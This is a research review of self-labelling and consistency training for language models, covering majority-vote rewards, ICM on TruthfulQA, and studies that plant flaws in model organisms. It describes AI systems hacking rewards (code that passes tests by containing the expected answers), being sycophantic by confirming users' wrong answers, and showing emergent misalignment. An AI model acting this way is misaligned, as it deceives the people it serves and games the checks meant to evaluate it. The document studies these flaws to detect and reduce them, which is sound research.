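Even unrelated errors can slow learning by making the update smaller without changing its direction. If each response's label has an independent chance ε of being flipped, the expected update is 1 − 2ε times the true-label update. If a fifth of the labels are flipped, the expected update points in the right direction but is only 60 percent as large, and if half are flipped, it is zero.

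### Error structure and error rate

The propositions are algebra, so the real question is whether the errors in majority votes are in fact unrelated. Wilson and colleagues measured this on five Qwen and Llama models. They compared updates by their cosine, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated directions and −1 for opposite ones. Even two true-label updates had a cosine of only 0.37 to 0.84 when they came from different questions, because each question adds its own noise. The researchers corrected for this with the formula

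c = X / √(Y · Z)

X is the cosine between a vote update on one half of the questions and a true-label update on the other half. Y is the same measure for two true-label updates, and Z is the same measure for two vote updates. For majority votes, the corrected value was between 1.00 and 1.01 on every model; it can slightly exceed 1 by chance. On one Qwen model, the errors in the votes were about as unrelated as the gradients from a purely random reward.

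To separate the effect of how many labels are wrong from the effect of which ones are wrong, Wilson and colleagues then corrupted the true labels of a set of responses. They either flipped labels at random or marked the longest correct responses as wrong and the shortest incorrect ones as right. The table gives the corrected cosine between each resulting update and the true-label update.

| Share of labels flipped | At random | By the length rule |
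|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 20 percent | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| 30 percent | 1.04 | −0.13 |

The two sets of labels in each row are almost equally accurate but affect training very differently. When 20 percent of labels are wrong, training keeps its direction if the mistakes are random but mostly loses it if they follow the length rule. At 30 percent, mistakes that follow the rule turn training slightly away from the right direction, even though most labels are still correct. This is strong evidence that accuracy alone cannot show whether self-made labels are safe to train on.

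Other rewards with systematic errors ranged from harmful to nearly harmless. Rewarding responses only for length gave a corrected cosine of −0.42, worse than the length rule at any of the three rates. Self-certainty gave 0.90, or 0.97 after controlling for response length, and an existing reward model gave 0.98. The reward model's errors were slightly more aligned than those of the length rule, so alignment alone does not determine the harm. Proposition 2 implies that the harm also depends on how large the errors are compared with the true signal.

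The main comparison leaves out questions that the model answered correctly in all or none of its 16 responses, because true labels provide no gradient there. This excludes the questions the model never answered correctly, where entrenchment is a particular concern. When Wilson and colleagues included these questions for one model, the average direction was still right, with a corrected cosine of 0.985, within the margin of error of 1. But the individual update contained much more error, with misdirection in the batch rising from 0.43 to 0.75.

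### What happened over a training run

Wilson and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B-Base twice on the same questions, once with majority votes and once with true answers. They tested both models on MATH-500, taking 64 samples per problem. Before training, the most frequent answer was wrong on 66 of the 134 hardest problems. After 20 steps of training on votes, it was correct on 13 of those 66, or 20 percent. Random variation between samples would change only about 7 percent. On the other 68 problems, the most frequent answer went from correct to wrong in 3 cases.

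The model had not trained on these problems, so it must have learned something from other questions that helped it correct its top answers. Sharpening its answers to each question separately could not have corrected them.

But training on true answers worked better. Across all 500 problems, training on votes raised the accuracy of 64-sample votes from 0.747 to 0.772, while training on true answers raised it to 0.845. Single-response accuracy improved by similar amounts, 24 percentage points with votes and 26 with true answers. Training on votes therefore mainly taught the model to give on the first try the answer it would have reached by voting. This is largely what He and colleagues' account predicts.

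There was also some entrenchment on the training questions. At the start, the share of responses that agreed with the majority vote was 9 percentage points higher than the share that were correct. This gap grew to 15 points in the model trained on votes and stayed at 9 to 10 points in the other model. Wrong majority answers therefore became more common only in the model trained on votes.

Doubling the batch to 512 questions did not close the gap between the two models. Errors in the direction of single steps are therefore unlikely to explain the gap, but small errors may build up from step to step. Over nine steps, the average cosine similarity between errors at different steps was 0.03, compared with 0.40 for the true-label gradients and 0.001 for a random reward. The errors accumulated slightly faster than unrelated errors would.

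The run lasted only 26 steps, while the collapses on DAPO came after hundreds of steps, so the two sets of results may describe different stages of the same process. At first, a model's wrong votes are mostly unrelated and cancel out. If the model later starts giving the same answer to many questions, its errors align and reinforce one another. Measuring the alignment of errors through a collapse would show whether this happens, but nobody has done so yet.

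Fresh labels seem better for learning early in training, while the stored labels that Shafayat and colleagues used protect against a later collapse. Wilson and colleagues tested stored labels at step 20 by having the original model vote. Its votes were almost as accurate as the current model's, with 33 percent correct against 35, but the update they produced covered only 63 percent of the distance along the true-label direction, against 98 percent for fresh votes.

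### From mathematics to preferences

Mathematics may be unusually well suited to self-labelling, though the experiments do not test this inference. A mathematics question has one correct answer and many possible wrong ones. A slip in a probability problem and a misread diagram lead to unrelated numbers, while the same sound methods work on many questions. Wrong labels are therefore likely to scatter and correct ones to reinforce each other.

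A preference comparison has only two possible labels, and the replies in many pairs differ in the same few simple features, such as length, tone or agreement with the user. If a model mistakes agreement for helpfulness, its errors could share a direction, and more comparisons would not cancel them. Wilson and colleagues expect self-made labels to fail for this reason where many people share a misconception. Vectors add in the same way when a reward model learns from comparisons, so the argument should carry over to preference training.

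The cosine of 0.98 for an existing reward model is a reason not to assume that wrong labels add up. However, that model scored solutions to mathematics problems, where the responses it favours may usually be correct. A more direct test would use pairs of replies to factual questions in which the user states an opinion, sometimes a wrong one. Researchers could compare the update from the model's own labels with the update from the correct labels, then repeat the comparison with the opinions removed. If the cosine were much lower when users state opinions, the model's mistakes would be adding up and training it to flatter users.

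## Whether popular misconceptions survive self-labelling

Wilson and colleagues expect self-made labels to fail on popular misconceptions, where the errors would be systematic, but they tested only mathematics. A base model's training text also contains many corrections of these misconceptions, so the model may still label them correctly. The main evidence comes from the TruthfulQA benchmark, where self-labelling did very well.

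### How TruthfulQA tests for misconceptions

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, distinguish two reasons why a language model gives false answers. One is that it hasn't learned its training text well enough. When they asked GPT-3 for 1,241 × 123, it answered 14,812 instead of 152,643. The other is that the training text makes the false answer likely. They call such an answer an imitative falsehood. A larger model matches the text more closely, so it should make fewer mistakes of the first kind but more imitative falsehoods.

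Lin and colleagues looked for questions that produce imitative falsehoods by writing questions that some people would get wrong and testing them on the largest GPT-3. They dropped those it consistently answered correctly, which left 437, and then wrote 380 more without testing them. The questions cover 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracy theories. An answer counts as truthful if it states nothing false, so even "No comment" counts as truthful.

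The best model was truthful on 58 percent of the questions, compared with 94 percent for a human participant, and the largest models were generally the least truthful. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 described what a mirror is, while the largest answered that you would have seven years of bad luck. Larger models did better than smaller ones when Lin and colleagues changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia, so awkward wording does not explain the pattern.

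These results are now mostly of historical interest. In January 2025 the benchmark's creators released a version that pairs each question with one true and one false answer. In *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, they judged that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the strongest model they tested, was probably close to human accuracy, although the open models still had room to improve. Larger base models seemed to do better than smaller ones by then. Developers have since released much stronger models, so most of these myths probably no longer mislead the best ones.

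### Self-labelling on TruthfulQA

Wen and colleagues turned the benchmark into a labelling task, in which a model judges whether a given answer to a question is true. They fine-tuned the base version of Llama 3.1 70B on different sets of labels for 2,560 answers, then tested it on 1,000 others. The table also includes two methods that did not involve fine-tuning.

| Method | Test accuracy (percent) |
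|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on golden labels | 92.0 |
| Fine-tuning on the model's own labels, chosen by ICM | 90.9 |
| Fine-tuning on labels from GPT-4o | 81.9 |
| Contrast-consistent search | 63.0 |
| Zero-shot answers | about 60 |

This is the best evidence against entrenchment. A model that labelled answers by popularity would have marked the myths true and the corrections false, and its accuracy would probably have fallen below 50 percent. Such labels also follow a simple rule, so they might have been about as easy to predict from one another as the correct ones. ICM nevertheless found labels that were almost as useful as golden ones. ICM fell moderately short of golden labels with the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, so the larger model did better here.

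Shrivastava and colleagues give another reason for optimism. On TruthfulQA, the quarter of zero-shot answers in which the base model had the highest confidence were significantly more accurate than average. If the model had given high confidence to most of the myths, its confidence would have been a poor predictor of accuracy.

### How the consistency rule gave away answers

ICM used some information from the true labels when it labelled TruthfulQA. Wen and colleagues describe its consistency rule as "two different answers cannot both be true", but Shrivastava and colleagues found that the rule required two answers to the same question to receive the same label if their true labels matched, and opposite labels if they did not. The algorithm therefore had access to how the true labels grouped the answers to each question, though not to which group was true.

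Shrivastava and colleagues illustrate the problem with the question "What is the biggest city in Europe that doesn't host the national government?" London, Rome and Moscow are obviously wrong answers because they are capitals. Saint Petersburg is more tempting, but it is also wrong if Istanbul, which lies partly in Europe, counts as a European city.

Suppose a model gives each of the three capitals a probability of 0.02 of being the right answer, and Saint Petersburg a probability of 0.7. These numbers are invented, and the calculation treats the four judgments as independent for simplicity. If a logical rule allows at most one of the four answers to be true, the most probable labels are false for the capitals and true for Saint Petersburg, with a joint probability of 0.98³ × 0.7, or about 0.66, so the model would keep its mistake.

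The rule in ICM required all four labels to match, which left only two possibilities:

- All true: 0.02³ × 0.7 ≈ 0.000006
- All false: 0.98³ × 0.3 ≈ 0.28

"All false" is about 50,000 times more probable, so the model labels Saint Petersburg correctly even though the misconception remains in the model. The rule can help even if the model has no information about capitals. Four cities cannot all be the biggest, so a prompt that labels all four answers true contradicts itself, and the model may assign those labels a lower probability for that reason alone.

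Shrivastava and colleagues say that some of ICM's performance on TruthfulQA "might be due to leakage", but they do not estimate how much. Other results suggest that leakage did not produce most of the gain. When Wen and colleagues removed the consistency rule, accuracy on TruthfulQA fell only moderately. When Shrivastava and colleagues bootstrapped without the rule, each round brought accuracy closer to that of golden examples. The leaked information was also not enough by itself, since fine-tuning on zero-shot labels that the rule had corrected did not come close to matching golden labels on this dataset. The figure of 90.9 percent is therefore probably too high, but self-labelling would likely have improved on the zero-shot answers even without the leak.

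### Telling truth from style

True and false answers in TruthfulQA also differ in wording. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple decision tree could score 79.6 percent on the original multiple-choice version without seeing the questions. Several of the wrong options were often paraphrases of one another, so a test-taker could pick the odd one out. The benchmark's creators responded with the two-answer version and found that nearly all models scored higher on it than on the original, which suggests that the models had not been relying on this trick.

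But the wording of answers in the new version also gives clues to which are true. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, trained a simple classifier on six features of an answer's wording, such as its length, its number of negations and how much it hedges. The classifier told true answers from false ones 68.9 percent of the time without seeing the question. Negation was the strongest clue. On the project's website, the researchers report that 25 percent of true answers open with a negation, compared with 6 percent of false ones. Some of this gap is expected, since the right response to a myth is often "no".

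Judging by style alone scores well below 90.9 percent, but a model can learn to rely on style from TruthfulQA even when every label is correct. Namjoo and colleagues built a test of 131 misconception questions in which the style clues point to the wrong answer. The false answers are longer, hedge more or open with a negation, while the true ones are bare assertions. A classifier based on Llama 3.2 3B and trained on TruthfulQA scored 26.7 percent, below the 50 percent expected from guessing. After training on a cleaned set with most of the clues removed, it scored 45.0 percent.

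A model that labels its own data may pick up the same clues. A forum comment titled *How does an LLM explain it’s unsupervised labelling of TruthfulQA?* describes an informal experiment in which a model sorted the answers into two groups and then explained them. It described one group as factually correct and "nuanced", and the other as myths and exaggerations. A model's explanation of its own labels may be inaccurate, but this one fits the findings on style. Testing an ICM-trained model on the 131 reversed questions would show how much it relies on wording. Until that is done, a score close to that of a model trained on golden labels could mean that both models learned the same shortcut.

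### Misconceptions a model knows to be false and ones it shares

A model can repeat a misconception that it could identify as false. For example, it may repeat the superstition about broken mirrors when asked casually, but reject it when the task is clearly to judge facts. Self-labelling could correct this kind of error by making the task clear. In other cases, what the model learned in pretraining supports the false answer, and self-labelling can't correct the error because no change to the prompt brings out the true answer.

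Lin and colleagues noted in 2021 that researchers had no systematic way to tell whether a model "knows" an answer that it does not give. One rough method is to train the model on true labels for other questions. This teaches it the task but few new facts, so it probably already knew the answers to any test questions it then gets right. By this measure, a strong model already knows most of the correct answers in TruthfulQA. Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy rose from about 60 to 92 percent after training on true labels for other questions.

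The remaining 8 percent may include both shared misconceptions and mistakes in the benchmark. When Lin and colleagues asked an outside reviewer to check 100 questions, the reviewer disagreed with 7 of the reference answers, though they suspected that some of these disagreements were the reviewer's own errors. Even so, the 8 percent leaves little room to detect a misconception to which the model assigns high probability.

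Lin and colleagues' choice of questions has a similar effect. They needed a source for each correct answer, such as a Wikipedia page, so they could include only myths that someone had already corrected. The training text probably contained both the myth and the correction for most of these. The benchmark could not include a false belief that nearly everyone still holds, because Lin and colleagues would have recorded it as true.

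A model can recognize a misconception and still do harm by acting on it. *MedRedFlag* (2026) tested models on health questions that contain false assumptions. GPT-5 addressed the false assumption in 88 percent of cases but also accommodated it in 73 percent. If both figures cover the same responses, at least 61 percent did both. A model could therefore label isolated claims accurately, as in TruthfulQA, and still prefer a reply that corrects the user's mistake and then goes along with it.

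The experiments closest to testing shared misconceptions involve mathematics. The model that He and colleagues trained on 32 questions with wrong majority answers became almost unanimous in its mistakes. But those were errors of calculation or reasoning, not beliefs the model had learned from text. Canavan and colleagues list human beliefs among the features that might be more salient to a model than truth, but they tested other features, such as political leaning and a professor's answer. Shrivastava and colleagues also warn that simple self-labelling may fail where consistent and salient human beliefs are wrong.

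Researchers could test this with claims that experts overturned after a model's training data ended, so that the model has read only the mistaken view but the correct answer is now known. They could run ICM on these claims, train the model on the resulting labels, and measure whether it becomes more confident in the old view and needs more corrections to give it up. A rise in average accuracy, like the one on TruthfulQA, could hide both effects in the few questions the model still gets wrong.

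### Whether different models make the same mistakes

If different models make different mistakes, a developer can look for errors by comparing their labels. This would not reveal a misconception that all of them learned from similar text.

The 2021 results gave an early sign that models share such errors. Lin and colleagues selected their questions using only GPT-3, but the GPT-Neo and GPT-J models, which another group trained on a different collection of text, were also less truthful at larger sizes. Myths that appear in both collections would be more likely to carry over to these models than quirks of GPT-3. But a similar trend in overall scores does not prove that the models gave the same false answers to the same questions.

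*TriEval* (2026) reports that questions about deeply embedded cultural myths most often misled all the models it tested. The evidence is slight. The test had only 30 questions, and one of the four models, Claude Haiku, scored zero because it wrote explanations where the test required a single letter. The other three answered 12, 19 and 25 questions correctly, so at most five questions can have misled all three. We would expect all three to miss about one question by chance even if their mistakes were unrelated.

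A better comparison would count how often two models choose the same false answer on questions both get wrong. The questions would need several plausible false answers, because two models that are both wrong on a true-or-false question always agree.

### Moral and evaluative misconceptions

Some popular errors may be about what is good rather than what is true. For example, many people might judge a confident reply more helpful than a hesitant one, then change their minds after seeing how often confident replies mislead. Preference labels depend on many such judgments. No answer key exists to catch these errors, and reference judgments from crowdworkers, like those Alizadeh and colleagues used for moral questions, may contain them too.

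Scores from self-labelling methods also give little indication that a question has no clear answer. Canavan and colleagues tested methods on a mixed set of mathematics solutions and political claims, and the methods without true labels for the task were almost as confident about the political claims as about the mathematics. If a method gave the political claims middling scores, as it should, nearly all the variation in its scores would come from the mathematics. For every one of these methods, the mathematics contributed less than 60 percent of the variation, where 50 percent would mean that the two kinds of claim contributed equally.

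The forum comment on TruthfulQA also reports that a model sorting answers to moral dilemmas did not separate right from wrong. One group of answers stood for restraint, self-care and keeping to principles, and the other for assertiveness, duty and taking risks for a moral end. This is only one informal run, but each group is coherent, and a reasonable person could prefer either. A developer who used these labels to teach moral judgment might instead teach the model to be cautious or bold, depending on which group was labelled right.

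## Whether consistency training strengthens sycophancy and persona quirks

Sycophancy is easier to test than a shared misconception, because researchers can plant it in a model and measure whether later training makes it stronger. Africa and Mani, of the UK AI Security Institute, planted sycophancy and three other flaws in open models. They then applied seven kinds of consistency training, which pushes a model to give similar outputs across samples, prompt wordings or internal states. Two of the flaws usually shrank, but sycophancy usually did not, and in one model it grew sharply. Other researchers have used two of the same methods to make models less sycophantic, so the effect must depend on more than the method.

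### Four planted flaws

Researchers call a model with a deliberately planted flaw a model organism. Africa and Mani made 108 of them. Five models with 7 to 20 billion parameters received each flaw in five separate runs, and two Llama models with 70 billion parameters received each flaw once. The flaws were:

- Reward hacking. The models learned from examples such as code that passes its tests only because it contains the expected answers.
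- Emergent misalignment, which is broad bad behaviour that follows from training on narrow bad data. These models learned to give subtly risky financial advice. The test then asked open questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world.
- A spurious correlation. In the training data, restaurant reviews that mentioned "ambiance" were positive and the others were negative. The test used reviews that broke this pattern.
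- Sycophancy. In about 20 examples, a user gave the greatest common divisor of two numbers and the model confirmed it. The user was always right in these examples, but the models also learned to confirm wrong answers.

Each experiment had three phases. The first planted the flaw by fine-tuning. In the second, the flawed model answered a new set of prompts, and a consistency method turned its answers into labels. The third phase fine-tuned the model on those labels. Africa and Mani then compared the rate of flawed behaviour after the third phase with the rate after the first. Five of the methods produced labels in this way:

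| Method | How it makes a label |
|---|---|
| Self-Confidence | Draws three answers and keeps the one the model finds most probable, adjusted for length |
| Diverse-Decoding | Produces three answers by different procedures and keeps the one that a small separate model ranks highest |
| Multi-View | Asks for the answer in three formats and keeps the plain one if at least one of the others agrees with it |
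| Self-Refinement | Asks the model to improve its own draft and keeps the new version |
| Self-Rewarding | Asks the model to score its answer from 0 to 5 and puts the score in front of the answer |

The other two methods train directly on pairs of prompts, one with a misleading cue and one without. None of the seven methods measures mutual predictability, and their labels are whole answers instead of judgments about which answer is better. The results therefore apply to ICM only by analogy.

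### Why a stable flaw might grow

Africa and Mani expected consistency training to strengthen flaws that stay the same across samples and wordings, and to weaken flaws that vary. If a model flatters the user in every sample, any answer the method keeps will be flattering. If it cheats in only some samples, and differently each time, an honest answer may agree better with the other samples.

They prove a related result for methods that draw k answers to a prompt and keep the one with the highest score. Let η(s) be the probability that an answer with score s is flawed. Then

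P(kept answer is flawed) = E[η(highest of the k scores)]

where E is the average over possible draws. The highest of several scores tends to be greater than a single random one. If η rises with the score, selection therefore makes flawed labels more common, and drawing more answers strengthens the effect. If η falls with the score, selection makes them rarer. If η is flat, selection changes nothing.

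Suppose half of a model's answers get a high score, and 80 percent of those are sycophantic, as are 40 percent of the low-scoring ones. A random answer is then sycophantic 60 percent of the time. If the method keeps the highest-scoring of three random answers, it keeps a low-scoring one only when all three score low, which happens one time in eight. The kept answer is therefore sycophantic with probability 7/8 × 0.8 + 1/8 × 0.4, or 75 percent. With 16 answers, the probability is almost 80 percent.

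### Results by flaw

The second column of the table covers all seven methods, and the last column covers the five labelling methods in the smaller models.

| Flaw | Runs in which the flaw shrank | Average rate after planting (percent) | Average change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 43 of 174 (25 percent) | 77.6 | +4.2 |
| Spurious correlation | 86 of 173 (50 percent) | 40.3 | −0.3 |
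| Reward hacking | 111 of 175 (63 percent) | 76.1 | −9.1 |
| Emergent misalignment | 115 of 160 (72 percent) | 18.0 | −1.8 |

Sycophancy shrank in 25 percent of runs. The other 75 percent includes any runs in which it stayed the same, as well as any in which it grew.

Nearly all of the average increase in sycophancy across the five smaller models came from the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. Sycophancy rose by an average of 19.8 points in that model, which adds about 4 points to the five-model average, and fell by 0.2 points in the instruction-tuned version. On average, the other four models barely changed.

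Africa and Mani credit training on human feedback with protecting the instruction-tuned version. But the four models that barely changed as a group include Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B, which also appear to be base versions. The rise may depend more on something specific to Llama, or on how strong the flaw already was in each model. Starting rates varied widely around the average of 78 percent, so some models may already have agreed with nearly every wrong answer and had little room to get worse.

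The pattern was different at 70 billion parameters. Reward hacking rose by 23 points on average and did not shrink in any of the ten runs. The spurious correlation, which had hardly changed in the smaller models, shrank in nine of ten runs. Sycophancy rose by 8.2 points on average, though it shrank in four of the ten runs. Ten runs per flaw on two closely related models is weak evidence, but it is a reason not to assume that larger models will behave like the smaller ones.

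Some of the paper's figures are inconsistent. For Diverse-Decoding, the main text gives an average drop in reward hacking of 21.5 points in one place and 27.7 in another. The appendix tables support the larger figure, and the smaller one probably includes the 70-billion-parameter runs. The discrepancy is larger for emergent misalignment, which shrank in 61 percent of the smaller-model runs in one table and in 97 percent of 75 runs in another table with the same cutoff. Both effects are reductions whichever figures are used, but their sizes are uncertain.

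### Whether selection explains the rise

If selecting high-scoring answers made the models more sycophantic, those answers should have been sycophantic more often than low-scoring ones. Africa and Mani sorted answers into ten groups by score and found that the share of flawed answers usually varied by less than 10 percentage points across the groups. By their proposition, selection should then have little effect. In one test, training on a single answer per prompt also reduced reward hacking about as much as training on the best of several, and often more.

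They conclude that the main cause is a difference between the labels as a whole and the model's usual answers. Their evidence is indirect, since they did not report measurements of that difference.

Africa and Mani ran a control with plain self-training to see what selection adds. The model gave one answer to each prompt, always choosing the most probable next word, and trained on those answers. Reward hacking fell by 7.1 points, emergent misalignment by 0.8 and sycophancy by 0.7. They infer that training on a model's own answers weakens brittle flaws, while scoring and selection strengthen sycophancy.

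The comparison between methods only partly supports this. The next table shows the average change in sycophancy for each method. The plain self-training figure comes from four of the five smaller models.

| Method | Chooses or filters answers? | Change in sycophancy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain self-training | No | −0.7 |
| Self-Refinement | No | +7.8 |
| Self-Rewarding | No | +6.0 |
| Self-Confidence | Yes | +4.2 |
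| Multi-View | Yes | +4.2 |
| Diverse-Decoding | Yes | −1.7 |

The two largest increases came from Self-Refinement, which rewrites an answer, and Self-Rewarding, which adds a score to it. Neither method selects among answers. Apart from plain self-training, the only method with an average decrease does. Asking a model to review its own work may make its answers more agreeable, but that would be a different explanation from selection.

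Multi-View provides the clearest test of how selecting answers affects sycophancy. Like plain self-training, it takes the model's most probable answer, but it discards answers that disagree with the model's answers to the same question in other formats. On the same models and seeds, sycophancy ended up 7.2 points higher with Multi-View than with plain self-training. A difference this large would occur by chance about 4 percent of the time, and no other labelling method differed from the control on sycophancy at the usual 5 percent threshold. The result is most relevant to consistency-based labelling because Multi-View, like ICM, keeps answers that agree with other answers. But it is one borderline result among several comparisons and needs replication.

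Africa and Mani also used an outside reward model to choose the answers. Sycophancy fell in only 2 of 20 runs, and the average rise was 1.5 points. The effect therefore does not require a model to judge itself. However, reward models often give agreement high scores, so this rise may have a different cause from the others.

Testing the broader hypothesis, that coherent flaws grow and brittle ones shrink, requires a measure of coherence that does not depend on the outcome of training. For one such measure, Africa and Mani compared the labels that an 8-billion-parameter model and a 70-billion-parameter model produced for the same prompts. The labels differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy. This fits the hypothesis, but the sycophancy questions, which were about common divisors, may also leave less room for variety than the programming tasks used for reward hacking.

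Emergent misalignment fits Africa and Mani's hypothesis less well. They define it as coherent misbehaviour, which should have grown under their hypothesis, but it shrank most often. They also suggest that larger models hack rewards more coherently, which would explain the reversal at 70 billion parameters, but they did not measure this. The hypothesis could explain almost any result if researchers decide which flaws are coherent after seeing which ones grew.

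The planted sycophancy was also narrow. A model that has learned from 20 examples to confirm a common divisor may just have stopped checking the arithmetic. Consistency training might affect other kinds of sycophancy differently, such as agreeing with a user's politics or praising a weak essay.

### Studies in which sycophancy fell

Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, introduced one of the two methods that use pairs of prompts. It works as follows:

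1. Ask the model a question with no hint about the answer, and record its response.
2. Add a misleading cue to the question, for example that the user thinks the answer is B.
3. Fine-tune the model to give the recorded response to the question with the cue.

The method needs no true labels. Chua and colleagues measured how much more often GPT-3.5 chose a particular wrong answer when the user suggested it. After training, the difference fell from 23 percentage points to 3. In a control, the model trained on its own responses to questions without cues, and the difference fell only to 16. This plain self-training reduced sycophancy a little here and changed it very little in Africa and Mani's experiment.

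The training also helped against cues the model had not trained on. When a user responded to a correct answer with "Are you sure?", GPT-3.5 changed its answer 50 percent of the time before training and 17 percent after. But the trained model still often copied a faulty argument from the prompt, and its preference for answers in certain positions hardly changed.

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, added a version that works on the model's activations. Activation consistency training minimises

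L = average over l and t of ‖h_l,t(with cue) − h⁰_l,t(without cue)‖²

Here h_l,t is the vector of activations at layer l and position t of the prompt, and h⁰ is the same vector in the model before training. The average covers only the positions at the end where the two versions of the prompt have identical text. The method is meant to put the model in the same internal state before it answers, whether or not the user has given an opinion.

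The table shows how often each model avoided a wrong answer that the user had suggested, in percent.

| Model | Before training | Bias-augmented training | Activation training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 | 61.7 | 64.0 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 | 80.0 | 82.4 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 | 74.0 | 73.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 | 79.5 | 80.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 | 89.2 | 86.7 |

Bias-augmented training and activation training both reduced sycophancy in all four Gemma models. Gemini improved modestly with bias-augmented training, but its gain from activation training was within the margin of error. Accuracy on the same questions without cues mostly changed by no more than about two points, so the reduction in sycophancy did not come from the models losing the ability to answer.

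Bias-augmented training uses responses that the model wrote before training began. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, instead had the model answer the cued question afresh at each step. A frozen copy of the original model, the teacher, sees the question without the cue and gives a probability for each token (a word or part of a word) in the answer. Training reduces the difference

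δ_t = log P_student(token t | question with cue) − log P_teacher(token t | question without cue)

Suppose the user suggests C. If the student then writes "C" with probability 0.6 and the teacher would have written it with probability 0.1, δ is log 6, or about 1.8, and training makes "C" less likely. Across three models, this training reduced the share of answers that matched the user's wrong suggestion from 15.4 to 8.1 percent, compared with 11.2 percent after ordinary fine-tuning on stored responses. It also damaged other abilities less than ordinary fine-tuning did.

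### Why the results differ

These methods copy a model's behaviour from one prompt to another, so their effect depends on how the model behaves on the prompt without the cue. If it answers that the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18 is 6 when nobody suggests a number, training teaches it to say 6 to a user who thinks the answer is 8. If its answer to the prompt without the cue is sycophantic, training spreads the sycophancy. Irpan and colleagues warn that the same methods could make a model consistently unsafe, and Han and colleagues state that their method works only if the teacher behaves well on its version of the prompt.

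Irpan and colleagues started with ordinary models, whose answers to neutral prompts were mostly sound. Africa and Mani started with model organisms that were already systematically sycophantic, and they say this often showed in the models' neutral answers too. They use this difference to explain why activation training raised sycophancy by 18.8 points in their experiment and bias-augmented training raised it by 10.0.

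The principle is sound, but it may not fully explain these results. In Africa and Mani's example, the neutral prompt asks for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21. The user gives no answer for the model to agree with, so its response can be sycophantic only if the planted habit has spread to questions of a different form.

Another possible cause is that training damaged the models. One of the paper's appendix tables shows that the two methods averaged 28 and 26 percent on MMLU, a broad exam with four options per question, where guessing would score 25. The five labelling methods averaged about 52 percent. A model that can barely answer exam questions might confirm a wrong divisor because it cannot do the arithmetic. It might also be unable to hack rewards, which would fit the drops of about 50 points in reward hacking with the same two methods. However, other appendix tables do not match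 these averages, so it is unclear how much ability the models lost.

Reducing sycophancy in this way can entrench other errors. When a model's answer to the neutral question is wrong, the training target is wrong too, and the model learns to keep that answer whatever the user says. Chua and colleagues chose the suggested answers at random, so their model was also trained to disregard some correct suggestions. All three studies measured sycophancy with wrong suggestions, so models scored better when they didn't adopt the user's answer. The results do not show whether the trained models became worse at accepting a correction.

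People also have to decide which part of a prompt is irrelevant and remove it. This is simple when a user suggests an answer to an exam question, but much harder when a user describes a quarrel with a friend and asks who was in the wrong, because the user's view of events is part of the question.

### Where the sycophancy comes from

The outcome of consistency training depends on how sycophantic a model already is, so it matters which stage of training made it sycophantic. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested the common view that human preference labels are responsible. It used SmolLM3 3B, OLMo 3 7B and Tülu 3 8B, whose developers published a copy of the model after each stage.

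They used three benchmarks. SycEval measures how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user disputes it. The Perez benchmark measures how often a model takes the user's side on political, philosophical and technical questions, where 50 percent would be neutral. ELEPHANT measures behaviour such as excessive validation or accepting a doubtful premise in response to requests for advice. The table gives the three models' average score after each stage, in percent. Higher scores mean more sycophancy.

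| Benchmark | Base model | After training on example responses | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | 67.8 | 54.9 | 52.3 | 52.1 |
| Perez | 71.7 | 85.4 | 88.5 | 92.9 |
| ELEPHANT | 47.2 | 78.3 | 78.6 | 78.4 |

Preference training made little difference to sycophancy on average. It raised the sycophancy score in four of the nine combinations of model and benchmark, by an average of 4.2 points. Most of the sycophancy came from pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which the model learns from example responses. Yang and colleagues also measured sycophancy in the training data, using a direction in each model's activations that made its answers more or less sycophantic. By this measure, the four most sycophantic datasets for every model came from supervised fine-tuning, which also used 7 to 43 times as many examples as preference training.

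Human preferences may still have contributed indirectly. Other language models that had gone through preference training wrote many of the example responses. In the preference data, the chosen responses were also more sycophantic on average than the rejected ones. All three models are small, so the balance may differ in larger ones.

These findings weaken the hope that a base model will provide sycophancy-free labels for consistency-based labelling. Tülu 3 starts from the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, the model in which planted sycophancy grew most. Before any assistant training, the base model already gave up correct answers 59 percent of the time on SycEval and sided with the user 72 percent of the time on Perez. Some of this may reflect a base model's tendency to continue the text it is given. But a labeller with that tendency could still prefer replies that agree with the user, much as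 most methods lost accuracy when the prompt mentioned a professor's answer.

Supervised fine-tuning also limits what pairs of prompts can fix. Much of the increase in sycophancy on ELEPHANT came from validating the user and avoiding direct guidance. A model may do both even when the user states no opinion for a researcher to delete, in which case its neutral answers would also be sycophantic.

### Persona quirks

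There is much less evidence on persona quirks, and the available results concern related traits or other kinds of training. None of these experiments gave a model a harmless mannerism, let it choose preference labels by their consistency, and then measured whether the mannerism had spread.

Emergent misalignment is the closest thing to a persona quirk among the behaviours planted in Africa and Mani's study, since training on narrow harmful data seems to change the model's whole character. It shrank in 72 percent of runs. But the average drop with the labelling methods was small, and in a check with different cutoffs, borderline answers declined more than severely misaligned ones. The persona is also not always unified. After training on six kinds of harmful data, some versions of Qwen 2.5 32B that gave harmful answers described themselves as misaligned, while others described themselves as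 aligned. The shrinkage therefore does not show what would happen to a stable, harmless trait such as OpenAI's goblins.

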